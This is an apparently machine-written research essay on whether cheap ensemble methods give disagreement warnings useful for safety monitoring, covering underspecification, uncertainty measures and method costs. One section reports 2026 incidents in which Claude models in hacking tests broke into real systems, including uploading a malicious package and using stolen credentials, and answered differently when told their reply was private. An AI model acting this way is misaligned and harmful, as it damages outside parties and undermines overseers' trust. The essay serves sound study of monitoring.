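# Do cheap ensemble approximations capture the disagreement that matters for safety?

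## Ensembles, disagreement and the kinds of novelty at stake

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that do the same task and whose predictions people average or compare. The older reason for building ensembles is that averaging tends to make predictions more accurate. When the members give very different answers for one input, engineers also take this disagreement as a warning that the input is unlike the training data, and they can send the case to a person or stop the system.

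The straightforward way to build an ensemble is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, which is usually too much computation for a large language model. Approximations get several members from roughly one run: Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network, masked ensembles switch off fixed parts, snapshot ensembles keep copies saved during training, and adapter ensembles fit several small add-on modules to one shared model. Whether these approximations give the warnings that matter for safety, as well as warnings about blurred photographs, depends on what makes their members disagree.

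### Why models that fit the same data differ elsewhere

Training selects a model by its score on examples, but many quite different models can earn nearly the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the training domain that the developers kept back for testing.

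One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In the textbook model, early infections grow exponentially at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. To take round numbers, suppose the case counts show growth of 0.25 per day. A disease that each carrier passes to 0.5 people a day for four days fits those counts (0.5 − 0.25). So does a disease that each carrier passes to 0.35 people a day for ten days (0.35 − 0.10). Early counts cannot distinguish the two diseases, but if nobody intervenes, the four-day disease infects about 80% of the population and the ten-day disease about 97%.

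Neural networks have far more room for this. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, described fifty image classifiers of one standard design that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test photographs, but it varied across seeds by orders of magnitude more on some sets of pixelated, blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs.

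In a newer experiment, the usual scores were poor predictors of these differences. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small Transformers (the architecture behind language models) on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in random seed, and their final losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Low pretraining loss barely helped identify the good models, since only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the best 15. Accuracy on questions like those used in fine-tuning, where the median model scored 0.89, barely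 helped either.

They also fine-tuned seven of the models fourteen times each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline. This suggests that adapter ensembles would miss much of the disagreement, because their members differ only in what happens after pretraining. But the models were small, the world was synthetic, and a result from speech recognition suggests the opposite. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech language model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings in six runs that started from identical weights. The six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run with the best audiobook score did worst. Evidently, members that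 share every starting weight can still perform very differently when the source of the data changes. However, both studies compared scores over whole test sets, and a warning system relies on disagreement about individual inputs.

Disagreement between seeds also depends on model size. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much language models' next-word predictions differ when only the seed changes. During training, the models first converged, then diverged sharply. The larger ones then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Predictions remained less consistent across seeds for rare words and content words than for common ones. Convergence in larger models would reduce false alarms on ordinary text, but it might also suppress true alarms if those models converge on the same mistakes.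 The measurements don't show whether they do.

### Why people read disagreement as a warning

Google PAIR's 2023 interactive essay *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* illustrates the usual argument with a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier can only answer with a digit, so it may label a picture of a shoe a "2" with full confidence. Another classifier, trained from different starting weights, may be just as confident that the shoe is a "7". Training pushes the ensemble's members toward the same answers on inputs like the training examples, but little constrains their answers on other inputs, so disagreement suggests that the training data lacked similar examples.

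Disagreement among ensemble members is decent evidence that the data don't determine the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they do, because members with the same architecture and training examples may make the same mistakes.

A model can also be unsure for two reasons, and only one calls for this kind of alarm. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous, and more training would not help. This uncertainty comes from noise in the data and is called aleatoric. With the shoe, the model lacks knowledge that more data could supply, and this uncertainty is called epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the split is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of model and the features it receives. An X-ray that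 is ambiguous alone may be clear next to a second one from another angle.

### Measuring disagreement

The standard measure tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with entropy, a number that is zero when a prediction puts all its probability on one answer and largest when it spreads the probability evenly. For a prediction p over several classes,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c and the unit is the nat. Take M members with predictions p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their average. Three quantities follow:

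- Predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the averaged prediction. It measures total uncertainty.
- Mean member entropy, (1/M) Σ H(p_m), is how unsure the members are individually. By convention it stands for noise in the data.
- Disagreement is the difference, H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m). By convention it stands for missing knowledge.

The difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member. Researchers who use it to pick which examples to label next call it BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, write it as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

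An example with two members and two classes is enough to show what it does. The left column gives the probability each member assigns to class A.

| Members' probabilities for class A | Predictive entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, when the truth is class B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

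Predictive entropy is the same in the top three rows, so entropy alone cannot distinguish cases where both members are uncertain from cases where they contradict each other, but a measure of disagreement can. When both members assign a probability of 0.5, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. When one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, each is nearly certain and at least one is badly wrong, so a person should review the case.

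Members that give 0.6 and 0.4 favour different classes, yet the mutual information is close to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg report the known criticism that mutual information understates missing knowledge when members give diffuse but distinct predictions. One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, over all pairs of members. It gives about 0.04 for the mild pair and 2.25 for the confident one. This average is more sensitive, but it has no upper limit, so a single near-zero probability can dominate it.

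No such refinement helps with the bottom row. Both members are almost certain of the same wrong answer, so every measure of disagreement is zero. This shared error worries safety researchers because an alarm based on ensemble disagreement stays off, and the low predictive entropy makes the answer look unusually trustworthy.

Measuring spread with losses gives the same result. Spread is then the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. For the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth, Abe and colleagues show that spread equals the variance of the members' predictions. The 0.99 and 0.01 pair has a spread of 0.48, so pooling lowers the loss by 0.48 from the members' average. The pair that is confidently wrong together has a loss of 1.96 out of a possible 2 and a spread of zero.

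Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement is a useful warning. Using ensembles of five independently trained image classifiers, they compared familiar test images with images that had surface shifts, either because they came from new sources or because they were artificially corrupted. Both disagreement and the uncertainty of the individual members rose on the shifted images. Among images on which the members were equally unsure on average, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. They report that the result also holds for Monte Carlo dropout and two other cheap methods. This suggests that disagreement adds little to a single model's own uncertainty. We can't tell from these tests whether the same is true of inputs on which every single model is confident and the danger lies in something other than the look of the image.

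### Surface shift and safety-relevant novelty

Surface shift is a change in the look or source of the inputs that leaves the meaning of the task unchanged. For example, a blurred photo of a heron still shows a heron, and an eye scan from a new camera still shows the same disease. Much of the published evidence on ensembles concerns roughly this kind of change. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, rate methods largely by benchmarks that compare one image collection with another, or clean images with corrupted ones. Some of those benchmarks also include new classes of object, but that novelty is still visible in the images.

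Safety-relevant novelty is a change that separates what the system learned from what its developers intended, whether or not the input looks unusual. This section covers three kinds.

Misgeneralization is competent behaviour in a new situation that follows a rule or goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is ordinary incompetence under a surface shift. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the scene looked normal, and the agent navigated as skilfully as before but followed the bot, incurring repeated penalties. A better-known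 case is an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

Shah and colleagues connect this directly to underspecification in their formal account. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a model's parameters both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the model's inductive bias, its built-in lean towards some solutions over others. To the extent that the result depends on chance, an ensemble may contain members of both kinds, which will disagree. If it depends on the bias, every member learns the same wrong rule and the disagreement is zero. Much of the argument over ensembles and safety depends on how often each of these happens.

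A deception-relevant context is a situation in which a model with unintended goals would gain by misleading its overseers. For example, an agent is in one when it finds that the monitoring software is switched off. It may learn this from a single unremarkable log entry among thousands.

An adversarial input is one that an opponent or an optimizer chose to make the model err. For example, someone might try ten thousand wordings of a forbidden request and keep the one that works, which may read like any other request. If the attacker can also observe the ensemble's disagreement, they can keep searching for a wording on which all the members err together, a difficulty that blur doesn't pose.

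### Ordinary inputs, changed facts: the 2026 simulation incidents

A series of accidents in 2026 shows that the important fact can change completely while the inputs stay ordinary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of text hidden on a fictional company's machines. The model was told in all four prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

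Little within the task showed at a glance that the target was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had pointed out in July that test environments of this sort include realistic details on purpose. A realistic target is therefore no clear sign of a real one. A login page on a stranger's server can return much the same text as one in an exercise, but the people who would be harmed are different. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

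The July report called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had received false information. The September assessment withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the preceding transcript and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

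Nobody ran an ensemble on these transcripts, so the implications for ensembles are inferred. The copies had the same weights as the original, yet the answer changed from 1% to 79% when the context was removed. The evidence was recognisable, but the context biased its interpretation. Ensemble members given the same transcript would all be exposed to the same bias. Separate training might or might not weaken it, since a different internal model, in its own incident, spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped its attack only much later, when it recognised the mistake.

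Variants of an agent could write very different things and still act in almost the same way, so a monitor that measures disagreement has to choose correctly between comparing their text and comparing their actions. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%.

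The incidents also include a mild example of a context relevant to deception, in which a model's answer changed with its supposed audience while the facts stayed the same. When investigators interrupted Mythos 5 with a question about real-world harm, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, compared with 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic regards the effect as small and found no attempt by any of the models to conceal evidence, so this does not prove deception.

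Researchers disagree about which ensembles, if any, could catch this sort of novelty. Some hold that cheap ensembles are good enough, because members from a single training run already disagree where it matters and the money is better spent elsewhere. Others hold that members must be trained independently, because members that share weights or a training history stay too close to one solution. A third, more pessimistic view is that no ensemble can reveal the errors its members share, and that training them separately on the same data leaves the most dangerous of those errors in place. A fourth view is that members must be trained to disagree, using an objective that pushes them towards different rules for the same data, because chance alone will not produce the differences.

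## How each method makes its members, and what it costs

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so an ensemble method has to vary something to get different predictions. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023) sorts these methods by whether the variation comes from the model, the inputs or the optimization process. When disagreement serves as a warning, what the members share matters at least as much as what varies. If a mistake comes from weights that all the members use, or from something the model learned before they separated, they will probably all make it and the system will give no warning.

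### Independently trained ensembles

The most expensive method is the simplest to describe. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe:

1. Draw separate random starting weights for each of M networks of the same design. They recommend M = 5.
2. Train each network on the whole training set, shuffling the examples separately each time.
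3. Average the predicted probabilities to get the ensemble's answer, and compare them to measure disagreement.

The training runs exchange no information, so they can proceed in parallel on different machines. They differ in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, which gives each network its own random resample of the data and leaves out about 37% of the examples, but it made the results worse. The members of a standard independently trained ensemble therefore share an architecture, an objective and every training example, so a systematic error in the labels would affect all five.

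When the answer is a number, each member predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The variance of the pooled prediction is then

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)²,

where μ* is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the members expect, and the second is their disagreement. Two members that predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, have a pooled variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

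Five members take five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. Gillis and Trappenberg note that five is a common choice because adding more members brings diminishing returns.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets the outputs of a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, so that units cannot depend too heavily on particular other units. Engineers usually turn it off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The method runs the same input through the network T times, drawing a new random selection, or mask, for each pass, and uses the variance of the T outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Each masked version of the network counts as a member.

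Monte Carlo dropout works with any network that already uses dropout, and it needs no further training. Gal and Ghahramani made 1,000 passes to draw their figures but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. They also rotated a handwritten "1" in twelve steps, a surface shift, and made 100 passes at each. The network's answer changed from 1 to 5 to 7 as the digit turned. For the images it called a 5, the scores of the competing digits overlapped widely across passes. A system could use this kind of overlap to decide which images to refer to a person.

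Their larger claim was that dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution over possible weights and updates it on the data. The resulting posterior gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Samples from the posterior agree where the data settle the answer and disagree where they don't, as a warning system requires, but computing the posterior exactly is impractical for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately fits the distribution of masked networks to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places probabilities directly on functions. Each pass can then be interpreted as a draw from an approximate posterior.

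The main objection is that the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. For example, five heads in ten tosses leave a coin's bias quite uncertain, while 500 in 1,000 nearly settle it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distribution produced by dropout at a fixed rate doesn't narrow this way. Copying every training example a thousand times leaves the distribution of masked networks unchanged, because training minimizes an average loss and duplicates don't change an average. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it illustrates the problem.

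A small case shows why this matters. In a network with one hidden layer, if each hidden unit stays on with probability p, the variance of the output across masks is

p(1 − p) Σ c_j(x)²,

where c_j(x) is the amount that unit j contributes to the output for input x. A single unit that contributes 2 and stays on 90% of the time adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36. The formula contains neither the number of training examples nor any record of whether one of them resembled x. Training does affect the contributions, so the data matter indirectly, but a familiar input that excites many units strongly can produce more disagreement than a strange one that excites few.

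An experiment in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) is consistent with this. They trained networks on points from a curve with a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian reference methods became more uncertain inside the gap, but the variance from dropout stayed about the same across the whole range. Pooling dropout networks trained from different seeds increased the uncertainty in the gap, but required several training runs. Gal and Ghahramani had more encouraging results when they extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond its last measurements. Uncertainty kept growing in networks whose units have unbounded outputs, but levelled off in networks whose units saturate. The formula suggests that this is because unbounded contributions can keep growing as the input moves away from the data. Both experiments test missing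 stretches of simple curves, not surface shift or safety-relevant novelty.

Dropout's defenders had already accepted part of the objection. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argued that the dropout rate must fit the data and shrink as the data grow. Earlier users had trained networks at several rates and kept the best, which takes a lot of compute for large models and is impossible for an agent that keeps collecting data. *Concrete Dropout* adjusts the rate during training instead. Gradient methods cannot do this directly with masks made of zeros and ones, so the paper uses masks with values anywhere between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends. It also adds a term to the loss that pulls the rate towards 0.5 and weakens as the number of examples grows. On noisy points from a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000.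 Osband and colleagues reply that this improves the approximation in the long run but doesn't guarantee how fast.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find dropout more plausible as an ensemble with shared weights than as a Bayesian posterior if nobody tunes the dropout rate to the data. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 0.1 worked best on a collection of small photographs but performed badly on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where the experimenters switched to 0.05. Because the rate scales the variance, an alarm threshold chosen at one rate would probably be wrong at another.

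### Masked ensembles

In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) attribute dropout's weakness to constantly redrawing its masks. Any unit may have to work with any other, so training pushes all the masked networks towards similar predictions. Their method, Masksembles, fixes a small set of masks before training. It picks one at random for each training example and runs each test input once per mask.

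The masks come from a short procedure. Suppose that each of five members should keep u units in a layer:

1. Write five rows of u × S zeros, where S is a setting of at least 1.
2. In each row, change u randomly chosen zeros to ones.
3. Delete any position that is zero in all five rows, since no member would use that unit.

S controls the overlap. Each mask keeps a fraction 1/S of the positions, so two masks have about u/S units in common and cover 2u − u/S between them. The common fraction is therefore about

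(u/S) / (2u − u/S) = 1/(2S − 1).

At S = 1 the masks are identical, so there is only one model. At S = 2 two masks share about a third of their combined units, and at S = 3 about a fifth. As S grows further, the members stop sharing units and the ensemble becomes more like five separate models. Adding more masks makes the method more like dropout, because with enough masks training uses each one only once. The equivalent dropout rate is 1 − 1/S.

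Reducing the overlap by moving from S = 1 to S = 2 makes the layer almost twice as wide if each member keeps the same number of units. If the layer stays the same size, each member can use only half of it. The comparison with separate models applies only to the layers that have masks, because all five members share every other layer.

### Snapshot ensembles

Snapshot ensembles take their members from different moments of one training run. The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step, and it usually falls as training goes on. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, lower it almost to zero, save a copy of the weights, raise it abruptly and start again. If each cycle lasts L steps and the highest rate is α₀, the rate at step t is

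α(t) = (α₀/2) · [cos(π · ((t − 1) mod L) / L) + 1].

This gives a learning rate of α₀ at the start of a cycle, half that in the middle and nearly zero at the end. By then the weights have settled into a minimum, a setting that small changes cannot improve. The jump in the learning rate then moves them out of that minimum, and the next descent may end in a different one. Huang and colleagues split 200 passes through the data into five cycles of 40, which gave five members. Only the first cycle starts from random weights, so the differences between members come from further training, the jumps in the learning rate and the order of the examples.

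Huang and colleagues also tested two variants. In the first, they saved copies at regular intervals under an ordinary learning-rate schedule. The last few copies gave highly correlated predictions, apparently because they had settled into the same minimum. In the second, they drew new starting weights at the beginning of every cycle. This produced independently trained members using the compute of one run, but each member received only a fraction of the usual training. This variant was competitive for a smaller network and fell behind for a larger one, though it overtook the snapshots when the training budget was high. Members that share a training history are thus individually better, and when training is short this can outweigh the benefit of starting afresh. However, Huang and colleagues judged the variants by accuracy, and weaker members that make different mistakes might be more useful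 for a monitor.

Researchers disagree about whether the jumps lead to different solutions. Huang and colleagues blended the weights of the final snapshot with those of earlier ones and found that error usually rose in between, which suggests separate minima. But Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that snapshots typically stay in the same broad region, because they come from one trajectory.

### Two methods for larger models

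Storing five complete copies of a model is a serious problem when one barely fits in memory. BatchEnsemble and adapter ensembles instead share one large set of weights among all members and give each member its own small modification.

In Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, member i multiplies the shared weight matrix W, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two vectors:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ).

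The vector r_i rescales the layer's inputs and s_i rescales its outputs. According to *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), each member adds p + q numbers to a layer with p inputs and q outputs, whereas a separate model would add pq. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000, five separate models need 5 million weights and BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. The software repeats each input once per member and processes all the copies in a single batch. This still takes several times the arithmetic of a single model, but hardware with spare capacity can do much of it at once. Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speed-up for a four-member BatchEnsemble over a conventional ensemble.

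The randomness comes mainly from the starting values of the vectors. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares values scattered around 1 with values chosen at random from +1 and −1. The random signs give every member the same weight magnitudes but a different pattern of signs. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that the members can still end up almost identical in small image classifiers.

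Adapter ensembles begin with a pretrained model, usually a language model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained matrix W* and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. Member m therefore uses

W_m = W* + α B_m A_m,

where α is a fixed scale. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, built ensembles of five this way from LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion weights. The full model takes up 25 GB and one adapter about 30 MB. Each adapter has roughly 6 million trainable weights, or about 0.05% of the total.

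Randomness enters through A_m, which starts with random values. B_m starts at zero, so the correction is zero too, and before fine-tuning all five members are exactly the same model. Working out the first step shows how they separate. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, averaged over the same examples for every member. After one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the correction is

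−η α² G A_mᵀ A_m.

All the members receive the same G, but each filters it through its own random A_m, so each learns from a different, limited part of G. Later steps move the members further apart, especially if each sees the examples in a different order, but the frozen weights never change.

### What five members cost

The table shows how much storage five members need, as a multiple of the storage for one ordinary model. The BatchEnsemble figure is an extrapolation from Wen and colleagues' network, where four members needed 10% more weights than one.

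| Method | Training runs | Stored weights | Forward passes per input | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently trained from scratch | 5 | 5 | 5 | No weights or training history |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 5, often more | Initial weights, all training, final weights |
| Masksembles | 1 | 1, or more with wider layers | 5 | Initial weights, training and final weights wherever masks overlap |
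| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 5 | 5 | Initial weights and early training |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | About 1.1 | 5, in one batch | The large weight matrices, from start to finish |
| LoRA ensemble | 1 pretraining, 5 light fine-tunings | About 1.01 | 5 | Pretraining and the frozen final weights |
| One pretrained model, fully fine-tuned five times | 1 pretraining, 5 fine-tunings | 5 | 5 | Pretraining, and so the initial weights for fine-tuning |
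| Five separately pretrained models, each fine-tuned | 5 pretrainings, 5 fine-tunings | 5 | 5 | No weights or training history |

Training an ensemble in a single run can still require extra computation. Zamyatin and colleagues describe two ways of training BatchEnsemble. One divides each batch of examples among the members, so each member trains on only a fraction of the data at every step. The other trains every member on every example and takes longer. A similar choice arises with Masksembles, because assigning one of five masks to each example means each member trains on about a fifth of the examples in every pass through the data.

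The savings are also mostly in training and storage. A monitor that checks every message or action must run the forward passes each time, and a snapshot ensemble takes as much compute to run as five independent models. Letting the members differ only near the output can reduce this compute. Gal and Ghahramani's digit classifier had dropout only before its last layer, so the software could compute everything below that once and repeat only the final step. But Gillis and Trappenberg point out that uncertainty confined to the last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features beneath it. If the shared layers turn an honest report and a deceptive one into the same internal values, every member receives the same input for both, and comparing the members' outputs can't distinguish the two reports.

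The researchers who introduced these methods tested them mainly on visible kinds of novelty, if they tested novelty at all. Lakshminarayanan et al., Durasov et al. and Wen et al. used unfamiliar or altered images, among other tests. Wang et al. fine-tuned models on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested them on questions from other subjects. Huang et al. focused on accuracy on ordinary test images.

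### Why fine-tuning alone makes a partly cheap ensemble

A language model acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a task. Suppose a team takes one pretrained model and fine-tunes all its weights five times with different seeds. For a model the size of LLaMA-13b, the team has to store 125 GB and run five full models on every input. That much storage and computation makes the result look like an ensemble of independently trained models. But all five members started with whatever the original model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes, so they only approximate an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

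Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate starting weights are crucial to conventional ensembles, and that starting every fine-tuning run from the same pretrained weights removes this source of randomness. The random values in each adapter's A_m restore some of it, but only for what the model learns during fine-tuning.

The Bayesian version of the method makes this limit explicit. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) treats the adapters as an approximation to the posterior given the fine-tuning data, with the pretrained weights held constant. Disagreement among the adapters can reflect uncertainty about what the fine-tuning examples imply, but not directly about what the pretraining text implied, because all the adapters share the same pretrained weights. For instance, if pretraining led a model to treat confident prose as a sign of truth, five adapters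 trained to detect false statements would all start with that tendency. They would differ in it only if fine-tuning corrected it in some adapters and not in others.

Developers often add a penalty during fine-tuning that grows as the model's predictions move away from those of the pretrained model. In an ensemble, this penalty pulls every member towards the same reference. Wang and colleagues point out that such constraints can strengthen the correlation between members, though they found that ensembles usually still improved accuracy and calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on multiple-choice questions. Members can produce a modest gain of that kind without having learned different rules.

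It is unclear how much disagreement the shared starting point removes, because Yang and Park's results for small Transformers conflict with Ginjala and colleagues' results for speech models. A team that wants more independent members can separate them earlier, for example partway through pretraining, but must then run all the training after the split five times, once for each member. Giving the members no shared training history takes five separate pretraining runs, and even then they would normally learn from the same text.

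## The view that cheap ensembles are good enough

Few developers can pay for five pretraining runs, so without a cheap ensemble they would often have none at all. The argument for cheap ensembles is that they work almost as well as full ones. In some direct comparisons, their uncertainty estimates match those of independently trained models, and the money saved could buy something more useful, such as a larger model to handle the uncertain cases.

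### Masked ensembles against separate models

The most favourable direct comparison comes from Durasov and colleagues' work on Masksembles. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and gave every ensemble four members. The separate networks each started from random weights, so they shared no pretraining.

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a model that assigns 90% confidence to its predictions and is right 80% of the time has an error of 0.10. To test whether uncertainty could be used to detect unfamiliar images, they mixed the test photographs with pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and ranked all the images by uncertainty. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen house-number picture ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen test photograph. Guessing gives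 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| CIFAR-10 | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | Masksembles | Independently trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Calibration error | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AUROC against house numbers | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Size, relative to one network | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Training time | 10 min | 12 min | 16 min | 40 min |

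Masksembles matched the separate networks on all three quality measures in 40% of the training time. It also matched them under 19 kinds of artificial corruption at five severities, and outperformed dropout, whose rate the experimenters had tuned carefully.

On ImageNet, Masksembles was kept to the size of a single network. Its calibration error was 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the overlap between masks, compared with 0.02 for separate networks, 0.03 for dropout and 0.07 for one network. Training took 55 to 70 hours, compared with 200 for the separate networks. Masksembles was less accurate than the separate networks, which scored 0.74. Its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.70 as the overlap shrank and each member had less of the network to use.

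This is a good result for someone choosing an image classifier, but it is weaker evidence about warnings. A single network already scored 0.91 on the house numbers, only 0.03 below the best score. The only uncertainty score that Durasov and colleagues define among their metrics is predictive entropy, which also rises when all the members are uncertain in the same way. Masksembles could therefore match separate networks on that score without matching their disagreement.

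### The 2019 comparison under dataset shift

Masksembles was partly a response to an earlier benchmark that favoured independent training. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks, trained separately from random weights, with dropout and several other methods. Two of these were last-layer methods, which keep a single network and vary only its final layer. They tested all the methods on photographs under 80 combinations of corruption and severity, newsgroup posts on topics absent from training, advertising records with scrambled entries, and DNA from unknown bacteria.

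The independent ensembles did best on most measures, and the first five members provided most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under medium or heavy corruption, so size alone didn't explain the ensembles' lead.

Still, dropout did better than its ranking suggests. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its median calibration error was 0.034, against 0.037 for the ensemble and 0.127 for a plain network. The gap between dropout and the ensemble was wider in the harder cases, with errors of at least 0.174 for dropout and 0.110 for the ensemble in the worst quarter of corruptions. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once the experimenters had scrambled more than 60% of the entries.

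The last-layer methods fared worse. Ovadia and colleagues report that they often did no better than a plain network, and that on text from an entirely different source they gave wrong answers with more confidence than the plain network did. In the paper's ImageNet results, however, last-layer dropout had a median calibration error of 0.071, compared with 0.102 for the plain network.

This benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates Masksembles, BatchEnsemble and adapter ensembles. It showed that a method's calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to its calibration under shift. Anyone who claims that a newer ensemble approximation is good enough therefore has to show this under the kind of shift they care about.

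### Estimating disagreement from one trained model

If disagreement reflects what the data leave undecided, it might be possible to calculate it from a single trained model. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) does this by estimating how much a given prediction could change if the weights moved without making the fit to the training data much worse.

The calculation has three steps:

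1. Find the directions in weight space in which the training loss curves most steeply. These are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The data pin the weights down in these directions.
2. For a new input x, compute the gradient g(x), which records how much the prediction changes when each weight changes slightly.
3. Remove the part of g(x) that lies along the steep directions and measure the length of what remains.

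If the columns of U are the steep directions, the score is

E(x) = ‖(I − UUᵀ) g(x)‖.

To a first approximation, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction across small random moves in the flat directions, where the fit barely changes.

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates the idea. If x₁ and x₂ were equal in every training example, the data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but not how it is divided between the two weights. The flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, and the score is |x₁ − x₂|/√2. The input (1, 1) scores zero because every good fit agrees on it. The input (1, 0) scores 0.71 because the combination is new, although both values are ordinary. A method that can detect new combinations like this is closer to what safety requires than one that detects blur.

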